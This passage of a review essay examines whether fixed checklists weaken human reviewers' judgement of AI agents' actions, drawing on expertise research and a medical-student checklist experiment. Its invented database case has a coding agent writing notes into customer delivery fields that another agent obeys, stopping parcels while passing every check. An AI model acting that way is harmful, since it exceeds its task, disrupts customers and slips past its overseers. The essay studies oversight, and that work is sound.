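# Checklists and discretion in human review of AI: do fixed protocols weaken the judgement needed for new failures?

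## What reviewers of AI do, and how a protocol could weaken their judgement

In human review of AI, a person checks what an AI system has produced, or what it is about to do, before anyone relies on it. Radiologists check AI readings of scans, and programmers check code that AI systems have written. AI agents carry out tasks in several steps, using tools to do things such as run commands or edit files, and their users may approve or refuse individual steps. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide all such work into monitoring and intervening. Their grounds for intervening include both criteria fixed in advance and the reviewer's own professional judgement.

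How to balance those two grounds is an open question. A fixed procedure makes review more uniform and easier to audit, and helps reviewers remember what to check, but it may leave them less prepared for failures it does not describe. Practitioners in medicine, aviation and nuclear power faced this problem decades ago, and most of the older evidence comes from their work.

### Judging an output and approving an action

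A reviewer who judges a finished output can inspect all of it. In one of Gaube and colleagues' examples, an AI tool marks a suspected bleed on a head scan and gives a probability. A radiologist reads the same scan and corrects the report if the tool is wrong.

Approving an agent's action is a different job, because the reviewer has to judge something that has not happened yet, often from one command and a short explanation. The agent's request for approval is called a permission prompt. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes software that pauses the action, shows the reviewer some context, records the decision and then continues according to it. Mistakes also have worse consequences. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) points out that when a model uses tools, a small misreading can alter data or permissions, where before it would only have produced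 a wrong sentence.

The jobs overlap in practice. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 software developers, who rarely watched their agents at work and talked mostly about checking the results afterwards. But a result may not show how the agent reached it. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), an agent had to add new customer reviews to a spreadsheet. It read the existing reviews but failed to use them to filter out old ones, and each row it wrote could look correct by itself. Participants in that study inspected outputs and the agent's workflow, and compared sources, often within the same session.

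### Protocols, checklists and discretion

A review protocol is a written procedure that sets out what a reviewer must check, in what order, and when to approve, refuse or escalate a case (pass it to someone else). Many protocols contain checklists. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) sorts doctors' diagnostic checklists into two kinds. A content checklist lists specific things to look for, such as known faults or possible diagnoses; one for reading heart tracings includes calculating the heart rate. A process checklist gives general steps for thinking, such as asking "what else could this be?" The difference matters for failures that nobody foresaw, because a content checklist can include only what its writers thought of, while a process question applies to any case but gives no hint of where to look.

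Discretion is a reviewer's authority and ability to act on grounds that the protocol does not list. A reviewer may have one without the other, but needs both the authority to refuse a faulty change and enough understanding of it to see the fault. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, likewise hold that an effective overseer needs control over the system, access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role.

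Most real review combines lists with discretion. The code-hosting company GitHub's guide *Review AI-generated code* includes both a check for new warnings and the question "Does this code solve the right problem?" Another GitHub guide, *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, covers code changes proposed by AI agents and sets a timetable for reviewing them. The reviewer spends the first few minutes scanning the list of files, then looks for weakened tests and build settings before reading any application code. But how deeply the reviewer examines the rest depends on whether they judge the change to be narrow or complex. Most organisations are therefore choosing how much of the reviewer's time and standing the list takes up.

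### Listed, unlisted and novel failures

A listed failure is one that an item in the protocol describes. An unlisted failure is known to some people but missing from the protocol in use. A novel failure is new to both the reviewer and the people who wrote the protocol. These labels depend on the protocol and the people as well as on the fault. A novel failure becomes unlisted once the first person affected reports it, and listed once somebody adds an item for it.

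*Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) describes a similar, older scheme from nuclear and process engineering, which sorts events by how new they are to operators and to designers. Familiar events come up often. Unfamiliar but anticipated events are rare, though designers have prepared a procedure or a control for them. Unanticipated events require the operator to improvise. Vicente and Rasmussen argued that no list of events used in design can be exhaustive, since designers select the scenarios they judge likely and severe enough to consider. They also called unanticipated events the major cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems. But accident records overstate the share of events that procedures miss, because an event that a procedure handled well seldom becomes an accident.

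The case against a complete list is at least as strong for AI agents. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that nobody can list all of an agent's possible action sequences and failures, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. An organisation may also knowingly leave a failure off its list. In lecture slides, Hollnagel (2008) describes a class of "irregular" threats, taken from Westrum, which people can imagine but which are so many and so varied that preparing a standard response to each is practically impossible. His example is the Apollo 13 mission.

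Vicente and Rasmussen's category of unanticipated events includes both those that designers overlooked and those that nobody had ever seen. Defining unexpected events by the lack of a procedure blurs the same distinction, because an event can lack a checklist and still be common knowledge in the trade. For example, Shawn Pruchnicki, an aviation scholar quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, says resilience lies in the response to unexpected events that have no specific checklist.

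The difference between unlisted and novel failures affects how one reads experiments. A typical design would give reviewers a checklist, show them a case with a fault that the checklist omits, and count how many catch it. If their training covered the fault, the experiment tests unlisted failures by measuring how well reviewers recall the fault without a prompt. To test novel failures, the experimenter has to show that the participants had never met anything of the kind, and many studies that appear to test novel failures do not actually test them.

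Seeded faults, which are known errors planted on purpose among real cases to test or train reviewers, have the same limit, because whoever plants a fault has already thought of it. A programme that keeps planting the same faults also soon makes them familiar. Mitchell and colleagues and Kasneci and Kasneci still propose seeded faults as a measure of review. They have good reason to, because a high rate of unchanged approvals may reflect either a good model or a ceremonial review, as Kasneci and Kasneci observe.

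### An invented case

Suppose that an online shop tells a coding agent to merge duplicate records in its customer database. The agent writes a script and requests permission to run it. The reviewer has a checklist of five items:

1. A backup from the last 24 hours exists.
2. Every command that deletes or updates records has a condition that limits it to the intended records.
3. The automated tests pass.
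4. The script contains no passwords or access keys.
5. A second script exists that can reverse the change.

The script has a fault that item 2 on the list covers. One command should delete only the duplicates' old addresses, but it has no condition, so it would delete every address in the table.

The script also has a fault that isn't on the checklist. It locks the customer table while it runs, so the shop could not take orders for twenty minutes. Database engineers know this problem well, but the people who wrote the checklist worked with small tables and left it out.

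The novel fault is that the agent tracked its progress by writing notes such as "hold until merged" in the delivery-instructions field of forty customers' records. A separate agent that schedules parcels reads that field as instructions and would stop those deliveries. Neither the reviewer nor the people who wrote the checklist have seen an agent do this. The command that writes the notes has a proper condition, the tests ignore the field, and the reversing script would remove the notes, so the fault passes all five checklist items.

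### Four routes to a miss

A protocol might weaken reviewers' judgement by narrowing their attention, raising their confidence, making them feel they lack the authority to depart from it, or depriving them of practice. These are separate hypotheses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an overseer gathers cues until the evidence warrants intervention. In those terms, attention determines which cues reviewers notice, and confidence determines how much evidence they require. Their sense of authority affects whether they act once they have enough evidence, and practice affects whether they can interpret the cues.

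A checklist could weaken judgement by narrowing the reviewer's attention. The reviewer searches the script for delete and update commands and finds the one without a condition. She reads the note-writing command only far enough to see that its condition is in order, and doesn't take in the text it writes. She also misses the lock, because no item directs her to the running time. Recordings of gaze, or logs of what reviewers open, could support this account if reviewers with the list spent less time on the parts it leaves out, and missed more there, than reviewers without it. If they looked just as long and still missed the fault, there would have to be another explanation.

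In the confidence route, the reviewer notices the cue but the completed checklist leads her to dismiss it. Suppose the agent repairs the delete command, so all five items now pass. The reviewer has noticed "hold until merged" and finds it odd, but the five ticks lead her to assume it is harmless and stop reading. An experimenter could test this by asking some reviewers for a verdict just before they fill in the ticks and others just after, with equal time to read the script. More confident approvals of a faulty script in the group that ticked first would support this explanation. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that participants who used a new interface for checking an agent's work found errors faster and felt more confident, with no meaningful effect on accuracy. The interface spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It was not a checklist,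 so the finding shows only that a review aid can raise confidence without raising accuracy.

A reviewer can also see the fault, believe that it matters, and approve anyway. Perhaps the form tells her to approve whenever all five items pass, and if she refused she would have to explain to a manager why she held up work that met the rules. An experiment that recorded only approvals could not distinguish her from a reviewer who missed the fault. To detect this, researchers would have to ask reviewers privately what they saw. They could then add a line to the form that permits refusal on any other ground. If reviewers then refused more faulty changes, but no more of them noticed the fault, the obstacle was their lack of authority to refuse.

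Attention, confidence and authority can each act within a single review, but loss of practice takes months. When she started, the reviewer read every script line by line and would have worked out how long the table would stay locked. After a year of ticking items, the question no longer occurs to her. This is deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. It can also make her miss failures that the checklist covers. If the agent adds a condition that every record happens to meet, she may tick item 2 because a condition is present, having lost the habit of checking which records it selects. She has lost adaptive expertise, a term from theories of skill for skill that rests on understanding why a procedure works and so can be used where the procedure does not fit.

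A single session cannot show deskilling. Researchers would need to test reviewers without the checklist at the start and again months later, alongside colleagues who had reviewed freely throughout, and find a decline that persists after the checklist is removed. They would also have to separate out newcomers who never had the skill. Mitchell and colleagues warn both that reviewers may lose the skill and that newcomers may never learn it, but they attribute these problems to prolonged use of AI systems. Extending the warning to checklists would need separate evidence.

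Other effects can cause the same misses even without a protocol. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Complacency is checking an automated system less because it has usually been right, and approval fatigue is scrutinizing requests less when there are many to approve. A reviewer who approves the script at the end of a long day may be showing any of these. Measuring the protocol's own effect therefore requires a comparison with people who review the same work without it.

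### The case that a list helps

The opposite hypothesis is that a list improves the detection of failures it leaves out. A reviewer without one has to remember the backup, the tests, the access keys and the reversing script while she tries to understand what the agent has done. A list lets her settle these routine points in a few minutes and then give the rest of the script her full attention, when she could ask why a merge of duplicates should touch delivery instructions. Vicente and Rasmussen's design framework includes a similar idea, that an interface should not force people into more demanding thinking than the task requires but should still support them when they face something unanticipated.

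A checklist can also strengthen judgement through the other routes. A failed item may lower the reviewer's confidence in the whole change, since an agent that left out one condition may have made other mistakes. A junior reviewer who would hesitate to contradict a senior colleague can point to item 2 and stop the script. A list that gives the reason for each item may teach a newcomer how databases fail.

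Reviewers without a checklist don't necessarily read with an open mind either. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed assumed that the agent's plan faithfully described its work and that passing tests guaranteed correct code. Each assumption works like a one-item checklist that nobody wrote down or examined. The developers were describing their own habits, and the group was small, with 12 from a single company. Still, a reviewer with such habits could miss every fault in the shop's script, including the one that item 2 would have caught.

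To decide between the hypotheses, an experimenter would assign reviewers at random to work with or without the list and count catches of listed and unlisted faults separately, because a single total can mislead. Suppose, with invented figures, that the list raises the detection of listed faults from 60 to 90 per cent and lowers the detection of all others from 40 to 30 per cent. The list has then weakened judgement as its critics fear. But if *p* is the share of faults that are listed, reviewers with the list still catch more faults overall whenever 0.3*p* exceeds 0.1(1 − *p*), or when more than a quarter of the faults are listed. If each unlisted fault does nine times the harm of a listed one, the list prevents more harm overall only when more than three quarters of the faults are listed.

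## What theories of expertise predict about fixed procedures

Whether a year of working to a protocol erodes a reviewer's judgement depends partly on how people acquire judgement. Some theorists hold that people stop relying on rules as they become skilled, which suggests that a protocol could keep a reviewer at a beginner's level. Others have compared experts with simple formulas and found that the formulas usually did as well or better, so the judgement reviewers risk losing may be less valuable than they think. These theories grew out of work with pilots, chess players, nurses, clinical psychologists and schoolchildren, so their predictions about AI reviewers are inferences rather than findings.

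### The Dreyfus stages

Stuart Dreyfus, an operations researcher, and his brother Hubert, a philosopher, developed the best-known account of skill as a departure from rules while working on pilot training for the US Air Force. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980), in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, describe how a person learns from instruction:

- A novice applies rules to features that anyone can recognise without experience, such as an instrument reading.
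- A competent performer has met enough real situations to recognise recurring patterns, which the brothers call aspects. A competent pilot can see that the plane is too high on its approach, and knows guidelines for correcting this.
- A proficient performer sees a whole situation in the light of a goal, so that some aspects stand out and others fade. A pilot intent on landing ignores the terrain beyond the runway until he considers going around again. He still works out his action from memorised maxims.
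- An expert has met so many situations that each one brings an action to mind without any principle in between.
- A master has no further mental capacity, but has spells of absorption in which he stops monitoring himself.

In the invented case of the shop's database script, a novice reviewer would check that each delete command has a condition. A competent one might recognise a script that touches more fields than its task needs. An expert would immediately find "hold until merged" out of place, perhaps before she could explain why.

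The Dreyfus brothers warn designers of training against sophisticated aids that improve performance at one stage but hinder progress to the next, or even push the learner back a stage. If a review protocol is such an aid, a newcomer who follows it for a year will catch more of the faults it lists but stay close to the novice stage, and an experienced reviewer who has to adopt it will get worse.

In *The Scope, Limits, and Training Implications of Three Models of Aircraft Pilot Emergency Response Behavior* (1979), Dreyfus and Dreyfus expected that training pilots to identify emergencies from lists of facts would produce "at best, advanced novice behavior". A longer list would distinguish more kinds of emergency but take the pilot longer to work through. But they thought the Air Force's Boldface drills, fixed responses to obvious system failures, suited beginners and should help more of them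 survive.

The brothers also expect experts to use more than intuition when a situation is new. Their skilled pilot can notice that the remembered situation he has been working from no longer fits, and can switch to another. If nothing in memory fits, he reads the instruments, infers from theory which part has failed, and takes the action that instructors taught him for that failure. In *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021), the claim that experts do not solve problems likewise applies only "when things are proceeding normally". A reviewer who meets a novel failure therefore needs some theory of how databases and agents work, as well as a store of past cases.

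The evidence for the stages is mostly descriptive. It includes an ethnographer's account of learning to improvise jazz, studies of how chess players see the board, and interviews with pilots. The brothers defended their use of descriptive evidence by citing a study of judges who set bail. In the laboratory the judges followed published guidelines, but in court they relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers. The study is a good reason to be cautious about laboratory results, but it doesn't show that the judges decided better in court.

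Some of their other evidence is out of date. They pointed out that 1970s computer programs could not recognise faces or understand children's stories. Programs can now do both, but they learned largely from examples, so their success does not support using rules written down by experts.

One experiment that the brothers cite bears on how to word a protocol. Researchers asked 24 people which envelopes they would have to turn over to check whether someone had broken the rule "if a letter is sealed, then it has a 5d stamp on it", and 22 chose correctly. When the same people tested a rule of the same form about arbitrary symbols, only seven did. Reviewers may therefore apply a checklist item about customers' addresses more reliably than the same item worded in abstract terms.

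### Do rules prevent expertise?

In the Dreyfus brothers' stage model, experts do not follow rules, but the model does not justify concluding that rules prevent expertise. The brothers' best measurements come from an Air Force study of how pilots scan their instruments. Instructors found abnormal readings faster and more accurately than students. The students scanned in a systematic order, while the researchers could detect no pattern in the instructors' scanning.

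This study compared different people at one time. The instructors had presumably scanned in a fixed order when they were students, and if so, it did not stop them from becoming instructors. Researchers would have needed a group of students who scanned freely from the start to learn whether the fixed order delayed them, and instructors who went back to a fixed order to learn whether it harms experts.

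In the stage model, learners also normally begin with rules. They advance by gaining concrete experience, so a protocol holds them back only if it deprives them of that experience. A reviewer who completes a five-item checklist and then reads the whole script sees the same cases as a colleague with no checklist, but a reviewer who reads only the lines the items mention misses some of them. The model therefore gives much more reason to worry about protocols that take up all of a reviewer's time than about short ones.

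The brothers also report that expert pilots fly worse when they stop to reflect on what they are doing. A checklist might disturb an expert reviewer in the same way, but that effect would end when she put the checklist down, whereas deskilling would last. She may avoid the effect if she can read the script first and fill in the list afterwards, which a pilot cannot do during a landing. The brothers' warning about training aids is plausible but still needs a test, since they offer no case in which an aid held a learner back.

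### Rasmussen's three levels

Jens Rasmussen worked at a Danish atomic energy laboratory where, according to the blog post *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (Surfing Complexity, 2026), he designed a reactor control room and studied how technicians traced faults in electronic circuits. In *Skills, rules, and knowledge; signals, signs, and symbols, and other distinctions* (1983), he sought models that covered both routine work and unfamiliar conditions. His three levels (skill, rule and knowledge) are ways of controlling an action, and one person can use all of them within an hour.

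*Rasmussen*, a set of lecture slides by Johnson, defines three levels of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour runs without conscious control. In rule-based behaviour, a person applies a stored procedure learned from teaching or experience. Knowledge-based behaviour occurs in unfamiliar situations, where the person has to form a goal, choose a plan and test it.

Rasmussen also distinguished between signals, which are continuous sensory data, signs, which stand for a state of affairs and trigger a stored action by convention, and symbols, which a person can reason with. The same mark on a screen can be a sign or a symbol. A reviewer who treats "all tests pass" as a sign moves on to the next item, but if she treats it as a symbol, she understands that certain tests ran on certain code and can ask which fields they ignored. A content checklist encourages her to treat most of what she sees as signs.

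People also make different kinds of errors at each level. Johnson notes that people who work by rules may misclassify the situation, apply the wrong rule, or recall the right rule incorrectly. A written protocol largely prevents faulty recall but does little to prevent misclassification, and a new failure often looks like an ordinary case. The script that writes notes in a delivery field looks like any other merge, so the reviewer has no cue to stop applying rules and start reasoning.

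Rasmussen's scheme does not settle whether using a protocol for a year does harm. Quick routine checks leave more time for knowledge-based reasoning. But if the protocol resolves nearly every case, the reviewer rarely reasons at that level and may be out of practice when she must. Lisanne Bainbridge counted this difficulty among the "ironies of automation". A reviewer without a protocol would not stay at the knowledge-based level either. The Josie King Foundation observes in *Human Performance* that people move from knowledge-based towards skill-based performance as they gain expertise. After a year, this reviewer would have her own unwritten and perhaps unexamined rules.

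### Routine and adaptive expertise

In *Two Courses of Expertise*, the psychologists Hatano and Inagaki (1984) thought that people who practise the same procedure can develop different kinds of skill. They contrast routine experts with adaptive ones. A routine expert is fast, accurate and automatic as long as the materials and conditions stay the same. An adaptive expert can also explain why the procedure works, or at least judge which variations would work and change it when conditions change.

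Their examples come from growing plants. An amateur who follows instructions in a greenhouse with automatic heating and humidity can raise African violets for years without learning what the flowers need. A farmer sees how crops respond to different weather and diseases each season. If he has even a rough idea of how plants grow, he can learn from these observations why crops respond as they do, which helps him in an unusual year.

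Routine practice still has some wider benefits. Third-grade pupils who took abacus lessons after school became faster and more accurate at adding and subtracting on paper and used fewer faulty methods, but they understood carrying and borrowing no better. The most advanced abacus users could repeat 15 digits forwards or backwards by picturing them on an imaginary abacus, but their memory for letters or the names of fruit was ordinary. By analogy, a reviewer who has checked a thousand delete commands should be quick at checking conditions in other scripts, but she won't learn from this practice alone why an agent's notes in a delivery field are dangerous.

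Hatano and Inagaki suggested that three conditions favour adaptive expertise. The work varies in ways that people cannot fully control, so they have to adjust their methods. Little depends on the immediate result, so they are free to experiment. The people around them value understanding over speed. Hatano and Inagaki called these ideas speculative and said the evidence was scant, but they did report an experiment in which college students translated a letter from English into Japanese. Students who expected to be evaluated spent longer on it and looked up more of the words they were unsure of, but did less to bring out the passages that required inference. A reviewer whose manager audits her completed checklists might become careful in the same narrow way, although translating one letter is very different from a year of reviewing.

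On this theory, the effect of a protocol depends on how an organisation uses it. Following the protocol could lead to adaptive expertise if reviewers see varied work, know the reason for each item and may propose changes. If they see near-identical scripts and their managers reward speed, they will become routine experts, with or without a protocol. Live review also gives little room to experiment, because leaving out a check could harm customers, but reviewers could use archived scripts to try out variations safely.

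### Deliberate practice

The psychologist Anders Ericsson, who studied musicians and other high performers, argued that long experience does not by itself make anyone an expert. He used the term "deliberate practice" for work on tasks designed to improve a particular part of a performance. The tasks are slightly beyond the learner's ability, and the learner gets feedback and tries again. People who simply do a job tend to improve until their performance is acceptable and automatic, and then stop improving.

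Ordinary reviewing is a job in this sense, because its purpose is to get the work approved, so Ericsson's account predicts that reviewers will reach a plateau within the year with or without a protocol. Reviewers should keep improving if they also spend an hour a week on archived scripts, writing down a verdict and a reason for each before finding out what the script did. The protocol would do harm mainly by taking up the time for this practice or by making managers think nobody needs it.

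Researchers disagree about how much practice explains differences in skill between people. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) accept that the type of practice and the learner's engagement affect how fast skill develops, but add that talent matters too, since most dedicated chess players never become grandmasters.

### The case for rules

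The theories so far assume that experienced people have a skill worth protecting. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl questioned whether they always do. He reviewed about 20 studies in which human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as academic success or violence. The formulas used only some of the information available to the judges but were more accurate in almost every study.

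Later reviews confirmed the pattern. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by Grove and colleagues of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63 studies, human judges did better in eight, and the other 65 showed no difference. Bishop and Trout, two philosophers, conclude that experts making high-stakes judgements would often do better to ignore most of the evidence and use a formula that a clever eight-year-old could work out.

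*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) makes clear that the argument is about how people combine information, not who gathers it. A clinician's impression can be a variable in a formula. Likewise, a reviewer could rate from one to five how strange a script looks, and a formula could combine that rating with the other items in the same way every time.

The formula need not be sophisticated. A linear model gives a case the score

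*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

where each *x* is a fact about the case and each *w* is the weight that the fact receives. In a proper linear model, a statistician chooses the weights that best predict the outcome. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that improper models, with weights chosen in other ways, are useful too. Giving every fact the same weight is the simplest example, and a checklist scored by the number of items passed is a model of that kind. But no choice of weights can make up for a missing fact.

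Formulas owe much of their advantage to consistency. Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970 with 29 clinicians who used personality test profiles to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he built a statistical model to predict their judgements from the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each model contained no medical knowledge beyond the clinician's own policy, and its only advantage was that it applied that policy the same way each time.

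Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein extended this argument to differences between judges in their book *Noise* (2021). They define noise as unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. For numerical judgements, the average squared error equals bias² + noise², where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. An organisation that reduces noise therefore becomes more accurate on average even if its bias stays the same. If one reviewer approves a script that another would refuse, the outcome depends on who is on duty. A protocol reduces this variation by making every reviewer check the same things.

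Uniform review makes unlisted and novel failures easier to miss. Suppose, with invented figures, that two reviewers working without a list each catch 40 per cent of such faults, and that they miss faults independently of each other. Together they catch 1 − 0.6², or 64 per cent. If a shared list lowers each reviewer's rate to 30 per cent and leads both to miss exactly the same faults, the pair catches only 30 per cent. Real cases will fall between these two, but differences between reviewers are useful when several people look at the same work.

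Supporters of rules also acknowledge their limits. According to Kahneman and Klein, people can build and rely on a formula only when they trust its list of variables, can measure the outcome, have a body of similar cases, and think it unlikely that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete. The benefits must also justify the investment in building it. When a failure is new, the list of variables was incomplete and there are no similar cases. The evidence for formulas is therefore strongest for listed failures and offers little guidance on finding a failure that nobody has seen before.

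### The broken leg

Meehl allowed for an exception, which the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl* calls the "broken leg" scenario. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer learns that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare to appear in the formula's data, so it has no variable for them, and the observer should override it.

An unlisted failure is a broken leg in this sense. A database engineer who sees that the shop's script will lock the customer table for twenty minutes knows what the effect will be, and she should refuse the script whatever the five items show. A novel failure is harder to judge. The reviewer can see the notes in the delivery field, but she does not know what effect they will have until she discovers that another agent reads that field. Until then, she has grounds to investigate but lacks the certainty that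 makes Meehl's example convincing.

People who are allowed to override a formula tend to find too many "broken legs", or exceptions that seem to justify overriding it. Clinicians who could depart from a formula's output did worse than the formula alone. Almost every case has some unusual detail, and a person can build a convincing story around it. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the parts of a story fit together rather than on the quality of the evidence, and that people can't tell whether an intuition is sound from how it feels. Someone who overrides a formula may also never learn what would have happened if they had followed it.

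A judge who correctly spots exceptions to a formula can still reduce accuracy by overriding it too often. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions and is right in 80 per cent of ordinary cases. Among 100 cases there are two true exceptions, which the formula gets wrong. A judge who finds both and reverses the predictions gains two correct answers. But each time she mistakes an ordinary case for an exception and reverses the prediction, her chance of being right falls from 0.8 to 0.2, an average loss of 0.6 correct answers. Four such mistakes lose an average of 2.4 correct answers, more than she gained. In general, if the formula is right in a share *a* of ordinary cases, and the ordinary cases she overrides are in effect a random sample of them, overriding helps only when true exceptions make up more than (2*a* − 1)/(2*a*) of her overrides. For *a* = 0.8 this is 37.5 per cent.

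This calculation treats all errors as equal, which they seldom are in review. A needless refusal may waste an hour, while a harmful script may take a week to repair. If missing a serious fault is fifty times as bad as refusing needlessly, the reviewer should refuse whenever she thinks the chance of such a fault is above 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. Meehl's supporters can reply that a formula could also weigh errors this way, and it could for the facts on its list, but it could not respond to a fact outside it. The difference in harm between the two errors supports letting a reviewer refuse a script that passes every item, but not letting her approve one that fails an item, where the evidence against overrides applies in full.

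### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein began their joint work expecting to disagree, since Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition and Klein had spent his documenting its successes. Klein and his colleagues had found that fire commanders usually acted without comparing options. A commander recognised the type of fire, thought of one plausible action, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if he foresaw a problem.

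Kahneman and Klein agreed that a person's intuition deserves trust only if the environment contains reliable cues to what is happening or will happen next, and the person has had adequate opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. In one study, nurses could detect serious infections in babies before blood tests came back positive. At first they could not explain how, but detailed interviews about specific cases revealed the cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Crandall, one of the researchers, and a colleague, Gamblian, later turned the findings into a course for new nurses. So written instruction can teach expertise as well as substitute for it.

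People may learn the wrong lesson from experience when they don't get good feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease, so each case seemed to confirm his skill.

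For reviewers, the more immediate problem is a lack of feedback. A reviewer who approves a script often hears nothing more about it, and any damage may appear weeks later in another department. A year of using her own discretion would then make her more confident without improving her judgement, so a protocol would have little skill to erode. Whether AI systems behave regularly enough to meet the other condition is a separate question.

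The two authors also explain how experience can help with a failure that nobody has seen. Klein regards the ability to recognise an anomalous situation as a mark of real expertise. Some physicians can tell that a case fits no familiar category before they know what it is, because they know what ordinary cases look like. Similarly, a reviewer who has read hundreds of ordinary merge scripts in full could notice that a new one is unusual because it writes notes in a delivery field. A reviewer who had read only the lines her checklist mentions would not know that this was unusual.

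Kahneman and Klein also treat procedures and judgement as compatible. They recommend the premortem, a method Klein devised for project teams. The members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster, take two minutes to write down every reason they can think of, and then read out their reasons in turn, starting with the leader. The steps are fixed, but the members draw on their own knowledge to find the reasons. A process checklist for reviewers could include the same exercise, which would also help people who hesitate to object, because everyone has to name a problem.

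### Where the predictions conflict

The theories differ on who benefits from a checklist. The Dreyfus model predicts that a detailed list will help newcomers and hold back experienced reviewers. Meehl's and Goldberg's results suggest that it will help experienced reviewers too, at least with listed failures, because experience does not make people consistent. A randomised comparison of review with and without the list could settle this if it reported results for the two groups separately. A list that helped newcomers but made experienced reviewers miss more unlisted failures would support the Dreyfus model.

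The theories also differ on what reviewers gain from a year without a protocol. Dreyfus and Dreyfus attribute expertise mainly to concrete experience, which reviewers accumulate whether or not they learn how their cases turned out. Kahneman and Klein hold that experience without feedback mainly produces confidence. Researchers could test this by having two groups review without a protocol for a year and telling only one group how its cases turned out. If the other group became more confident but no better at catching faults, researchers who blame a protocol for weak judgement would need to show that reviewers would have developed better judgement without it.

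The theories also disagree about the value of explanations. In their report on emergencies, the Dreyfuses expected the most skilled responses from pilots who had imagined many vivid situations, each paired with an action, with no stated principles to recall. Hatano and Inagaki would expect better results from people who know why each step works. To test this, trainers could give one group of reviewers many worked cases without reasons, and another group fewer cases with the reasons for every checklist item. Both groups would probably do about equally well on familiar faults, so the test would have to use failures that neither group had seen.

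These theories conflict most sharply over discretion. Research in Meehl's tradition implies that most departures from a protocol will be mistakes, while Klein would expect experienced reviewers with good feedback to depart from it for good reasons. An organisation could test which prediction holds by recording each time a reviewer refuses a script that passed every checklist item, along with the reviewer's reason, and then running the script on a copy of the database to see what it would have done. It would also have to run a random sample of the approved scripts, because a reviewer who correctly refused one script might have approved twenty others that should have been refused.

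## Experiments and trials that compare checklists with unaided judgement

Most experiments on checklists last about an hour, which is too short to show deskilling, but they can test whether people do worse with a list that omits the right answer than they would have done without it. Researchers in Berlin and Bern tested this directly with medical students. Other researchers have compared checklists with unaided judgement among cardiologists, family doctors, programmers and surgical teams, but they rarely counted listed and unlisted faults separately.

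### A list with the right answer missing

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, asked 90 Berlin medical students in the fourth year of a six-year course to diagnose six simulated patients who were short of breath. Each case opened with a 30-second video of the patient, always played by the same actor. The student could then order any of 30 tests, such as a chest X-ray or an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity), and had to interpret the results. Finally, the student named a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it from 10 to 100. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing each student's group.

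The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. Thirty students gave only a final diagnosis. Another 31 also had to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them. The remaining 29 had the same writing task plus a content checklist of 17 possible diagnoses. One version of the checklist included the correct diagnoses for cases 1 to 3 but not 4 to 6, and the other version did the reverse. The researchers warned the students that the correct diagnosis might not be on the list.

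| Condition | Accuracy of final diagnosis | Right answer among those written down | Mean confidence | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 0.49 | – | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Writing task only | 0.53 | 0.69 | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| List with the right answer | 0.75 | 0.89 | 73 | 3 min 52 s |
| List without the right answer | 0.43 | 0.66 | 68 | 4 min 20 s |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the rise from 0.49 to 0.75, but it could easily explain the fall from 0.49 to 0.43. The students may therefore have lost nothing when the answer was missing. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect big effects, and the 0.43 comes from only 87 answers.

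The incomplete list does not seem to have narrowed the students' search. They ordered about 23 of the 30 tests, against 24 for students without a list, and the tests they chose were no less useful. They also spent 81 seconds longer on each case. They wrote down the right disease almost as often as students who had only the writing task, but chose it as their final answer less often. If that pattern is more than chance, the list made students worse at choosing between possible diseases after they had already thought of the right one.

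Confidence rose by about 10 points with either list, after adjusting for case difficulty and whether the answer was right. Students with an incomplete list were therefore more confident than students with no list, but were not correct more often. The warning did not prevent this, though we don't know how confident they would have been without it. Part of the rise may come from the writing task, because students who only wrote down their candidates were also about six points more confident, though that difference could be due to chance. The incomplete list did not seem to make students worse at judging when they were right. With or without it, they were about 10 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

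The students could name any disease, so the experiment does not test whether a list makes people feel they lack the authority to depart from it. The diagnoses missing from the list were known diseases, such as pneumonia and ventricular tachycardia (a dangerously fast heart rhythm), so the experiment tests failures that are unlisted but not new.

### How common or costly unlisted cases would have to be

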